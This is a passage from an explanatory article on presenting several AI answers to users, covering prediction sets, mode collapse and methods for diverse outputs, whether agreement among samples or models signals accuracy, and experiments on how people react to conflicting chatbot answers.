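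Under the strict rule, someone who would have found the right answer alone is certain to be wrong when the list omits it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, treat this as a harm that the system causes, and offer a way to keep its frequency below a limit that the designer sets. They estimate the harm from the answers people give without help, using an assumption that nobody can check directly about how people choose from shorter and longer lists. In data from two studies with people, they found a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm, so a hospital may not accept the setting with the best average accuracy.

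The strict rule also depends heavily on coverage. In Zhang and colleagues' hardest group of images, the top ten contained the right label only 20% of the time, so a strict rule would have capped accuracy there. People who were free to ignore the list reached 30%, and people without a list reached 52%.

The strict rule suits tasks where the designer has measured high coverage on recent cases and users have less information than the model. A doctor who has examined the patient may have information that the model lacks, and should be able to answer outside the list. The participants in the 2023 study were online workers who had no more information about the images than the model, so its result is weak evidence about doctors.

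### Lists or probabilities

Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set doesn't show how likely each entry is, so the best way to use it is not fully defined. Suppose a doctor looking at a photograph of a skin complaint thinks eczema is 60% likely, psoriasis 30% and melanoma 10%. The software then shows her a 90% prediction set containing eczema and melanoma. She could respond in at least three ways.

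- She can share 90% between the two conditions in proportion to her earlier beliefs, and leave 10% for psoriasis. Melanoma is then 13% likely.
- She can treat everything on the list as equally likely, which makes melanoma 50% likely.
- She can plan for the worst condition on the list and act as if the patient has melanoma.

The list doesn't indicate which of these ways to use it, and some may serve her worse than ignoring it. People use such lists differently. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about 39% of the people with prediction sets said they looked at the suggestions first and then judged them, while about 23% said they formed their own idea first and then checked it against the list.

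The cut-off for a prediction set depends only on how often the right answer must appear, not on how much it matters to miss a particular one. Calibrated probabilities let a doctor take this into account. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 7% of the patients to whom the model gives a 7% probability of melanoma turn out to have it. If missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as sending a healthy patient to a specialist, the doctor should refer anyone whose probability is above 1/21, or about 5%. She should therefore refer a patient at 7%, but a prediction set with the bird app's cut-off of 15% would leave melanoma off the list. A designer can lower the cut-off for dangerous conditions, but the lists will be longer.

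The case for prediction sets is that calibrated probabilities are hard to get. Hullman and colleagues point out that the data needed to fully calibrate them grows exponentially with the number of possible answers, while conformal prediction works even when the model's probabilities are poor. They also cite work showing that prediction sets are the best tool for someone who wants to limit the worst outcome, though not everyone has that goal. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) similarly justifies acting on prediction sets when the true probabilities are uncertain and the choice affects the outcome, such as which treatment to give. Even calibrated probabilities can mislead a doctor who has information the model lacks, such as how fast a mole has grown.

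The experiments don't settle this debate. Zhang and colleagues' results fit both sides, because the displays with probabilities did better on easy images, where the probabilities were reliable, and worse on hard degraded ones, where they weren't. Those displays also differed from the prediction sets in length, which confounds the comparison. All of these experiments scored people on accuracy and counted every mistake equally, so they can't show which display is better when some mistakes are much worse than others. None of them tested a list of varying length with a probability beside each entry. That design is worth testing wherever the designer has checked the probabilities against real outcomes.

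### Why free-text answers are harder

All of these experiments had a fixed list of possible answers, so the software could score every one. A chatbot's possible replies are unlimited. "Take it with food" and "Have it at mealtimes" mean the same thing, but the model gives each wording its own probability, so a correct answer with many possible wordings can look unlikely. Someone also has to decide whether each reply in the calibration cases is right, and a reply can be only partly right. If another model makes those decisions, the guarantee covers only what that model judges to be right.

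Multiple-choice questions avoid these problems because they come with a list of answers. Cresswell and colleagues cite earlier work that applied conformal prediction to language models answering such questions. For open questions, a designer could instead calibrate the number of samples to show. For example, the software could draw up to 20 samples for each of 19 questions, and a person could record the position of the first acceptable one. If the 18th smallest position is 6, showing six samples for a new question of the same kind gives, on average, at least a 90% chance that one is acceptable.

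This method gives the same number of answers for every question, so it loses the short lists that helped people most in Cresswell and colleagues' trial. To vary the number, the software would need some sign of uncertainty, such as the number of different meanings among the samples. The method also fails if two of the 19 questions have no acceptable answer among their 20 samples, because there is then no 18th smallest position.

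## Producing answers that differ in substance

The obvious way to make a set of options is to run the same prompt several times, but this often returns the same answer in slightly different words. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time, five samples will all give that answer 77% of the time. A 90% chance of getting at least one different answer requires 45 samples.

Models can keep giving the same answer even when hundreds would do. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, asked GPT-5.5 for a random city, and it repeatedly answered Valparaíso, Chile. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, put 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, up to eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. When asked to pick a word, the models chose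 "serendipity" 46% of the time. Some categories were more varied. For example, the most common country made up only 31% of responses.

Word frequency alone doesn't explain the models' answers. "Potato" is more frequent in English than "carrot", but only 4 of 828 answers named it as a vegetable. In just 14 of the 96 categories, the top answer was also the most frequent English word among the answers given.

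### Counting the options that really differ

Ten samples can contain ten wordings and only two ideas. To find out how many options there really are, sort the samples into groups that mean the same thing and work out each group's share, p. The effective number of options is then

exp(−sum of p × ln p over all groups).

The effective number of answers is the number of equally common answers that would be just as varied. If ten samples split into groups of 8, 1 and 1, and p is each group's share of the samples, the sum of p × ln p is −0.64 and the effective number is e^0.64, or about 1.9.

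| How ten samples split | Effective number of options |
|---|---|
| All the same | 1.0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 1.9 |
| 5, 5 | 2.0 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| All different | 10.0 |

The second and third rows have nearly the same effective number, but they would feel different to a user. At those rates, two new samples would disagree half the time under the even split but only a third of the time under the uneven one. The share of the largest group is therefore worth recording too.

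The hard part is grouping answers that are the same in substance. Software can match one-word answers exactly, but a person or another model has to read longer ones. Whether two answers count as the same also depends on what the user is deciding. Two Italian restaurants are different options for someone booking a table, but not for someone deciding what kind of food to eat.

### How training narrows the answers

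A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that stage its answers are fairly varied. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Usually they also collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Mode collapse appears during this later training, and many researchers blame the preferences.

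Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to what they call typicality bias: people who compare two equally good texts tend to prefer the more familiar one. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and found that the raters scored an answer as more helpful when a model without assistant training gave it a higher probability. They describe the reward that the assistant learns from as

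reward = quality + α × log(original probability),

where α is the strength of the bias. They estimated it at about 0.6. Training raises the reward but also penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities, and β is the weight of that penalty. Among answers of equal quality, the best solution is

new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any bias makes γ greater than 1, so common answers become more common. Suppose three equally good openings for a story start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and α is twice β, so that γ is 3. After training, their probabilities are 89%, 11% and 0.4%. This is like lowering the temperature to a third, but for whole answers rather than single words.

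The theory explains how preferences could cause collapse, but preferences may not be the main cause. Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems from one open model, Tulu 3, at each stage of its training. On a scale where 100% means the poems have nothing in common, the original model scored 45%, then 21% after supervised fine-tuning and 11% after preference training. Most of the variety had therefore gone before the model learned from any preferences. Parikh also found that supervised fine-tuning was the largest step towards the answers that all models share. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study with the opposite result, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training removed it. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in one test produced answers with a single meaning. The studies used different measures,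 which may account for some of the disagreement.

### Do different models give different answers?

If one model repeats itself, a designer might put the question to several. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that this helps less than one would expect. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, and reported 25 models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers compared the answers using embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can score how similar two texts are. Identical texts score 1.

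In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some identical phrases to describe an iPhone case.

Jiang and colleagues noted, for comparison, that answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2 for similarity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too low, since any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and another that describes it as a thief. Pairs of these answers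 typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains, but less than first appeared.

The original study also lacked a human comparison. "Time is a river" is among the oldest human metaphors, so many people might give it as an answer too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

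They don't dispute that the answers are concentrated. Of 750 metaphors for time they collected from 15 newer models, 81% used a river. Among the 617 answers that offered only one metaphor, 85% used a river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.9. At that 85% rate, five answers would all use a river 45% of the time. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and even there the models produced dozens of rarer metaphors, which a better request might bring out.

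Parikh's census avoids the problem with embeddings because it counts exact matches. It also compares models with people, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories that could be compared. One-word answers are a narrow test, but they reveal a problem with mixing models. Models that avoid the most common answer mostly give the second most common one. Mustard, for example, made up 91% of the condiments they named other than ketchup. This similarity between models also weakens any check that treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

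The choice of models matters more than how many there are. The assistants from the major companies gave the most predictable answers. Models with lighter training, or with training to play a character, gave the least predictable answers, but the quality was somewhat lower. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the most unusual, and 32% of its answers were ones no other model gave. In a sample of 22 of these, 15 were valid, and most of the other seven didn't belong to the requested category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

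### Why a higher temperature isn't enough

Answers get worse at high temperatures because most of the unlikely words are unsuitable. Suppose that at some point in a text one word has a score of 14, nine other good words have scores of 8, and 10,000 unsuitable words have scores of 0. The formula for temperature then gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | Favourite word | Nine other good words, together | Unsuitable words, together |
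|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 8% | 43% |
| 2 | 9% | 4% | 86% |

The other good words never get more than about 8% between them, because the unsuitable words take up most of the probability that the favourite loses. These scores are invented, but in May 2026 Banayeeanzade and colleagues reported the same pattern in real models. They tested 14 and concluded that calibration is what limits diversity. They use the word in a different sense from the melanoma example, to cover two things:

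- **Order:** the model should rank every suitable word above every unsuitable one.
- **Shape:** the model should spread its probability evenly over the suitable words.

In the invented example, the model ranks the words perfectly but distributes probability among them badly. Real models often rank words badly too, placing suitable words far down among unsuitable ones. The usual remedy of discarding every word below some cutoff then fails, because a cutoff strict enough to remove the unsuitable words also removes suitable ones.

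The losses in diversity multiply as the text gets longer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define diversity as the effective number of valid answers divided by the number that exist. They consider an idealised model that ranks all the suitable words first, with probabilities that fall by a constant factor from each word to the next. If nearly all of its output must be valid, its diversity can be at most 1/2 when the text has one point where several words would do. The limit is 1/8 with three such points and less than 1/1,000 with ten.

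To test how much variety the model could produce, the researchers restricted the first two words or word parts of each text to those that another model had judged suitable. The texts then scored 0.40 for variety. With settings that kept at least 80% of the output valid, the best ordinary cutoff scored 0.33 and no cutoff scored 0.25. The model can therefore produce good alternatives that ordinary sampling can't reach without also letting in nonsense. Larger models were only slightly better at separating suitable words from unsuitable ones.

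Sometimes one answer's score is so far ahead that raising the temperature adds little variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) covers prompts that ask a model to choose evenly among several options. More than 94% of the calls produced the same option, and for some prompts that option's score was more than 14 points ahead. A temperature of 2 cuts a 14-point gap to 7, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favor of that option.

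### Asking for several answers in one request

When software draws five separate samples, the model writes each one without access to the others. If one request asks for five answers, the model writes the fifth with the other four already in the text, so it can avoid repeating them. The single request takes no extra work to build and often works well.

Verbalized sampling, a method proposed by Zhang and colleagues, also asks the model to write a probability beside each answer. Their prompt requests five responses drawn at random, either from the full range of possible responses or only from those with a probability below 10%. They argue that a model asked for one joke gives its most typical joke, whereas a model asked for several jokes with probabilities gives a set that is typical of the whole range.

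For each kind of text, 30 people rated pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | Separate samples | List of five | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities as well mattered more. When the researchers asked for a story that began "Without a goodbye", a woman named Elara vanished and left one side of the bed cold in all three separate samples. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from a childhood friend, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapsed mid-set.

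Both kinds of list lowered the quality of the writing somewhat, as scored by another AI model, though less for larger models. Larger models avoided the loss when they reasoned step by step before writing the list. Quality also fell when a single request asked for too many answers. The people in the study rated only how different the texts were, so it is not known whether they would also have seen a drop in quality.

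A designer shouldn't show the model's stated probabilities to users as if they were measurements. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that models can describe a set of probabilities correctly and still not follow it. They told a small model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 68%. The best remedy without further training removed only 19% of the error across their tests. This matters a great deal for simulating a survey, where the proportions have to be right, but less for an option set, which only needs answers that differ.

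### Personas and random strings

Another approach is to change the prompt for each answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. The poet prompt more than tripled the variety on one measure based on embeddings. But when the researchers had a model label the idea in each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The most common idea did fall from 48% to about 34% of the answers that the model could label. The prompt changes therefore seem to have affected the wording more than the ideas. The researchers didn't test the quality of the answers.

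String Seed of Thought adds a random string of characters and has the model use it to make its choice, as a person might roll a die to pick a restaurant. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares it with plain sampling by asking a small model, Qwen3-8B, to name a shade of blue 100 times. Plain sampling gave 18 different shades, and the random strings gave 16. The comparison uses only one prompt, and the paper proposes a competing method, so the random strings may do better elsewhere.

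### Training a model to vary its answers

Developers who can train the model have more options. Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO) trains on the usual pairs of better and worse answers, but the better answer it picks must be both unusual and above a quality threshold. Spectrum Tuning trains on many different valid outputs, according to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026).

The method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, mode-conditioned reinforcement learning, gives the model a set of numbered roles. The instruction is no more than "You are role 3", and the model learns during training what each role should do. For each request, training works as follows:

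1. The model writes one answer in each of six roles.
2. A separate model scores the quality of each answer.
3. An answer earns a reward for being different only if its quality passes a threshold. The threshold comes from the scores of five answers by the original model to the same request. It is their lowest score plus a fraction of the difference between their highest and their average.
4. The size of that reward depends on how far the answer is from the most similar of the other five. Five near-copies and one oddity therefore earn little.
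5. Answers lose points for being too long, switching language or mentioning their role, which are easy ways to seem different.

Qwen3-8B then named 40 shades of blue in 100 tries. On a set of diversity tests, it scored 0.48 for variety, compared with 0.27 for the best version trained with DivPO. The extra variety didn't reduce its accuracy on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which rose by about 10 percentage points over the original model. If the designer leaves out the role, the model gives a single ordinary answer, which suits questions such as someone's date of birth.

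The main weakness of this evidence is that the training rewards distance between embeddings, and the variety score also uses embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that this distance is only a rough guide to whether two answers contain different ideas. The count of shades is better evidence, but it covers only one request. The results also come from a small model, and most designers use models they can't retrain.

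### Generate, group, filter, select

A designer can get varied options from an ordinary model by generating more answers than the interface will show and choosing among them. For example, if someone asks for ideas for a three-day team trip and the interface can show only three ideas, the system can generate more than three and select a varied set.

1. **Generate.** Request five ideas with probabilities in each of four separate calls, which gives 20. Use a large model, and add a second one if it is available, preferably one with a different kind of training. If the user's choice is likely to turn on something specific, such as the budget, ask for ideas that differ on that.
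2. **Group.** Sort the ideas by what the team would actually do. Say that 11 are mountain hikes, 5 are city breaks, 2 are cookery courses, 1 is volunteering and 1 is a cruise. The effective number of options is 3.3. Another model can do the sorting, but a person should check some of its groups. Embeddings with a fixed cutoff are a poor substitute, since at 0.8 they would merge a fifth or more of the pairs that contain different ideas.
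3. **Filter.** Remove anything that is wrong, breaks the user's conditions or is clearly worse than the model's ordinary answer. The cruise goes because it costs too much. Do this before choosing for variety, because the strangest answers are often the ones with mistakes.
4. **Select.** Take the best idea from each of the three strongest groups, here a hike, a city break and a cookery course. If only two groups are left after filtering, show two.

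Three ideas drawn at random in these proportions would be of three different kinds only 23% of the time. The procedure guarantees three kinds whenever three survive the filter, but it requires generating 20 ideas and doing some checking. For a question with one right answer, the designer should not push for variety in this way, because every additional kind of answer is wrong. Plain samples or the model's own ranking are better candidates there, and the coverage test shows whether extra answers are worth including.

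## When agreement among answers is a sign of accuracy

If a chatbot gives the same date for a battle five times out of five, the date seems more trustworthy than if it had given four different ones. Such a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so right answers will match while wrong answers will usually differ. This reasoning works only if the errors vary, because answers that contain the same mistake also match.

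### Two models that agree

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and every question has one right answer and four equally likely wrong ones. If the models err independently, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer a quarter of the time, which is 1% of all questions. They therefore agree on 65% of questions, and when they agree, they are right about 98% of the time (64/65).

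Now suppose the two models tend to get the same questions wrong, so that both are wrong on 12% of questions. Suppose also that one wrong answer is usually more plausible than the rest, so when both models are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. Each model is still right 80% of the time, but when they agree, their answer is right only about 91% of the time.

| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
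|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| One right, one wrong | 32 | 16 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3 | 4.8 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1 | 7.2 |
| How often agreement is right | 98% | 91% |
| Share of the first model's errors that the second contradicts | 95% | 64% |

For any two equally accurate models,

accuracy of agreement = (2a − 1 + b) / (2a − 1 + b + b × m),

where a is the accuracy of each model, b is how often both are wrong, and m is how often they give the same answer when both are wrong. The expression 2a − 1 + b is how often both are right. If the models always err together and always make the same mistake, b is 20%, m is 100%, and agreement is right 80% of the time. The second model then adds nothing.

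### Methods that compare one model's samples

Several methods treat agreement among repeated samples from one model as a sign of accuracy. The simplest is majority voting, or self-consistency, which runs a prompt many times and returns the most common final answer. This can work even for a model that is usually wrong. If 30% of the samples are right and no single wrong answer appears in more than 5%, the right answer wins the vote. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM on grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. That was in 2022, when models made more scattered errors. If one wrong answer appears in 40% of the samples and the right one in 30%, extra samples make the vote more likely to return the wrong answer.

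SelfCheckGPT (2023) looks for unreliable sentences in a longer text. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), it draws several more answers to the same prompt and measures how much they contradict each sentence of the first. If a biography says that a painter was born in 1841 and the other samples give 1838, 1852 and 1860, the sentence is suspect. But a false statement that she studied in Lyon would pass if every sample repeated it.

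Semantic entropy turns the disagreement into a number. Suppose someone asks when a small museum opened. The method, as *HalluScan* (2026) sets it out, goes like this:

1. Draw several answers to the question, say ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model checks. "1924" and "It opened in 1924" go in one group.
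3. Take the logarithm of the effective number of options, which is −sum of p × ln p over the groups' shares, p. If six answers give 1924, three give 1926 and one gives 1931, the effective number is about 2.5 and the result is 0.90.

The score ranges from 0, when all ten answers match, to 2.30, when all ten differ. Dividing by 2.30 puts the museum's score at 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. An application can warn the user whenever the score exceeds a cutoff.

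Semantic entropy can only detect errors that change from one sample to the next, which researchers call confabulations. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the semantic entropy is 0.

### When a model repeats its mistakes

Tests on recent models suggest that repeated mistakes now make up much of their remaining error. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results for models that answered each question on the American law school admission test five times. On one official test, the leading models gave five identical answers to 92–97% of the questions, and the few wrong answers were the same all five times. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, a vote over five samples corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made no correct answer wrong. A user shown five samples from such a model would nearly always see one answer repeated. That answer would usually be right because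 the model is accurate, and the repetition would add little evidence of its accuracy.

Voting has lost most of its value for the same reason. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found gains of under 2% with Google's Gemini 2.5 models, although 20 samples cost about 20 times as much as one. The smallest of these models became less accurate on one maths test once it drew more than 15 samples. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made small models less accurate on most of the hard science questions tested, and that agreement among the first few samples didn't predict which questions voting would help with.

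In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They counted an error as repeated if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They scored the method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four models and two sets of factual questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that repeated.

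The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since the researchers had selected errors that did not vary between samples. Their error counts are more informative. In two model families, errors that varied became much rarer as the models got larger, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Larger models are therefore more accurate, but a larger share of their errors cannot be detected by comparing samples.

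For *The Alignment Tax* (2026), Mingyi Liu sampled ten answers from a model, at a temperature of 1, to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Liu's software put two answers in the same group if they had at least 40% of their letter pairs in common. All ten answers fell into one group for 40% of the questions. Semantic entropy, which measures how answers are spread across groups, is zero for all of those questions, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5, no better than chance. A measure of how spread out the model's word probabilities were within one answer, which needs no extra samples, scored 0.60.

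Liu also compared two versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on 200 of the questions. The version without assistant training gave answers that all fell into a single group on 1% of the questions, compared with 28.5% for the assistant version. The title calls this effect a tax because the training that makes a model's answers less varied also removes the signal that sampling methods depend on.

Several of Liu's other results limit how far this finding reaches:

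- The rate differs greatly between assistants. It was 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1% for Mistral-7B.
- It depends on length. In a test of 50 questions, it fell from 32% to 8% when the limit on each answer rose from 40 tokens to 200. Part of this drop is mechanical, because long texts are less likely to have many letter pairs in common.
- It depends on how the software groups answers. Grouping by embeddings gave 79% instead of 40%, but Schaeffer and colleagues' work suggests that such a rule merges many answers that really differ.
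- Semantic entropy also did poorly on the questions that produced several groups, with an AUROC of 0.57. The lack of variety therefore explains only part of its failure on this test.

When all of a model's answers fall into a single group, they may be correct. When Liu asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, all ten answers correctly said that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body. Liu advises distrusting sampling methods if more than 5% of questions produce a single group, but a model that knew most of the answers would fail this check too. A better check is the share of a model's wrong answers that are the same every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when one small model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, answered questions about short passages, about 12% of its invented answers were the same in all ten samples.

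Liu tested only open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The law school test results suggest that repetition is at least as common in the leading models.

### When different models agree

A second model may not have learned the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, and found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. But Llama3.1-70B is five times the size, and would get many of those questions right for that reason alone.

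*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the overlap on a much larger scale, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The first had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The worked example uses this 60% figure. On the second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two wrong models chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

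Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and a Writer model, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong.

Models from 2026 still make overlapping errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. At 92% accuracy, two of them would both be wrong on about 5% of cases. Since there are only two options, two wrong judges always agree, so m is 100%. The formula then gives an accuracy of about 95% when two judges agree, compared with 99% if their errors were independent.

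Hossain and colleagues also express the loss as an effective number of judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The correlation among the three leading models was 0.56, so they provide about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21 and count as 3.5. Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones makes the errors more independent, but can cost accuracy. A mixed panel of 11 counted as 3.8 judges and voted correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

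Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found an even larger overlap. They gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. Manrique and colleagues attribute this gap to the shared errors, but the vote also counted weak models equally with strong ones. The vote still did better than the average model, which was right only about 75% of the time.

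In their data, unanimous answers were also more accurate than the best single model. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so at least 95% of unanimous answers were right, even if the models all chose the same wrong option on each of those 5. Some of the 5 questions were flawed. One asked about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include. The models were unanimous on only about a third of the test, though.

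*LLMs as a Jury* (Ning Liu, 2026) provides the best evidence that agreement is a sign of accuracy. Four models from different companies each solved a problem once, and their most common answer was used to choose among 12 answers from one of them, Qwen3-235B. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, this method was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the 12 answers. No way of choosing among the 12 answers could have done better, because none of them was right on the other problems. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was 2.6 percentage points, which could have been chance.

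The difference is in how wrong answers are distributed. A competition problem has hundreds of possible wrong numbers, so two models that get it wrong are unlikely to give the same one. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on these problems, but they did on 3% of the science questions and on 14% of a general-knowledge test with ten options per question. Some of the overlap that Kim, Manrique and their colleagues found may therefore come from the multiple-choice format, which offers only a few wrong answers. The four models were also weak on the harder tests, with their most common answer right on only 37% of the science questions, and stronger models tend to have more errors in common.

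### What a user can conclude

Agreement between samples from one model shows mainly that the model gives that answer a high probability. It is useful evidence of accuracy for calculations, where mistakes vary between samples, but weak evidence for facts that many web pages get wrong. Seeing the same answer a tenth time adds almost no evidence, because the software draws every sample from the same probabilities.

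Agreement between models from different companies is better evidence, but much weaker than agreement between people working separately. The company name is a poor guide to independence. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from the same company. Two chatbots that search the web may also have read the same page, as in the search about twins. A user who needs to be sure should check a different kind of source, such as the statute or the manufacturer's manual.

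It also matters what the answers agree on. Two answers can reach the same legal conclusion but cite different laws, and the citations then need checking separately. When Manrique and colleagues had the models write out their legal answers in full, only about half of the laws cited were correct.

Disagreement about a fact is more informative than agreement. In the worked example with shared errors, agreement raises the chance that a given model is right from 80% to 91%, while disagreement lowers it to 38%. In 23% of disagreements, neither model is right. When models disagree, a user should therefore look the answer up instead of choosing the version that reads better. For a specialised question, the majority answer isn't reliable either. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) notes that only a few models may have the niche knowledge it needs.

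Agreement isn't a sign of accuracy when many answers are acceptable. If three chatbots all recommend the same novel, that reflects a shared tendency, like naming the oak in Parikh's census. Disagreement just means that there is more than one good novel. Shared tendencies aren't limited to small models, since the 87 models from major labs in the census gave slightly more uniform answers than the whole group.

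A designer who wants to display agreement as a sign of confidence can use the same questions that measure coverage to check how often the models agree and how often the agreed answer is right. As with prediction sets, the questions have to resemble those that users ask, since models that are reliable on arithmetic may share a misconception about medicine. If the agreed answer is right 91% of the time, the interface should state that figure, because "two out of two models agree" sounds closer to certainty.

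## How users react when the answers disagree

Disagreement between AI answers helps people only if it makes them doubt the wrong answers more than the right ones. In experiments so far, people who saw conflicting answers usually relied on the AI less, often even when it was right.

### One passage, two or three

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, began by looking at how a chatbot's answers differ. They put 20 questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They got further answers by repeating the question, rewording it or asking whether the first answer was correct, and compared 60 pairs. The differences were of five kinds:

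- The main answers conflict.
- The main answers match, but one answer has more supporting details.
- The main answers match, but the supporting details are different.
- The details match, but one answer explains them at greater length.
- Only the wording differs.

The last kind was the most common, so much of what people read in a second answer is repetition.

The experiment used answers that conflicted on the main point and differed in wording. The researchers asked all 252 participants which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The right answer was the United Kingdom, which only about 20% of people in a pilot study knew or guessed. ChatGPT wrote one passage naming the United Kingdom and another naming Germany, and the researchers edited the two so that their supporting details matched. Each participant read one, two or three passages, in one of 14 arrangements that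 covered every possible order of right and wrong answers. Eighteen people read each arrangement.

Participants answered the question themselves before reading anything. The table covers only those whose answer differed from the AI's. Where there were three passages, the AI's answer means the majority answer.

| What people read | Right at first, AI wrong | Wrong at first, AI right |
|---|---|---|
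| One passage, or several that agreed | 18 of 19 switched to the AI's answer | 36 of 38 switched |
| Three passages that split two to one | 11 of 16 switched | 27 of 38 switched |

When the passages agreed, nearly everyone gave up their own answer, including people who had been right. When the passages split, about 70% did. Seeing a split kept some people from accepting a wrong majority answer, but it kept about as large a share from accepting a right one. These are small numbers, and the table leaves out people who read two conflicting passages, since a tie has no majority.

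After reading, people rated the AI's ability and answered three comprehension questions. The first question asked for the main answer and counted only the United Kingdom as correct, so the comprehension score partly measures whether people believed the right passage. Inconsistency lowered the rating by 0.16 standard deviations and raised comprehension by 0.13. It improved comprehension when people read two passages but had no significant effect when they read three.

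Raw comprehension scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed. Disagreement was linked to higher comprehension only in a regression that adjusted for other factors, such as the share of right passages and whether the first one was right. With two passages, this adjustment can't separate the effect of conflict from the effect of having one right passage, because two passages conflict exactly when one is right and the other is wrong.

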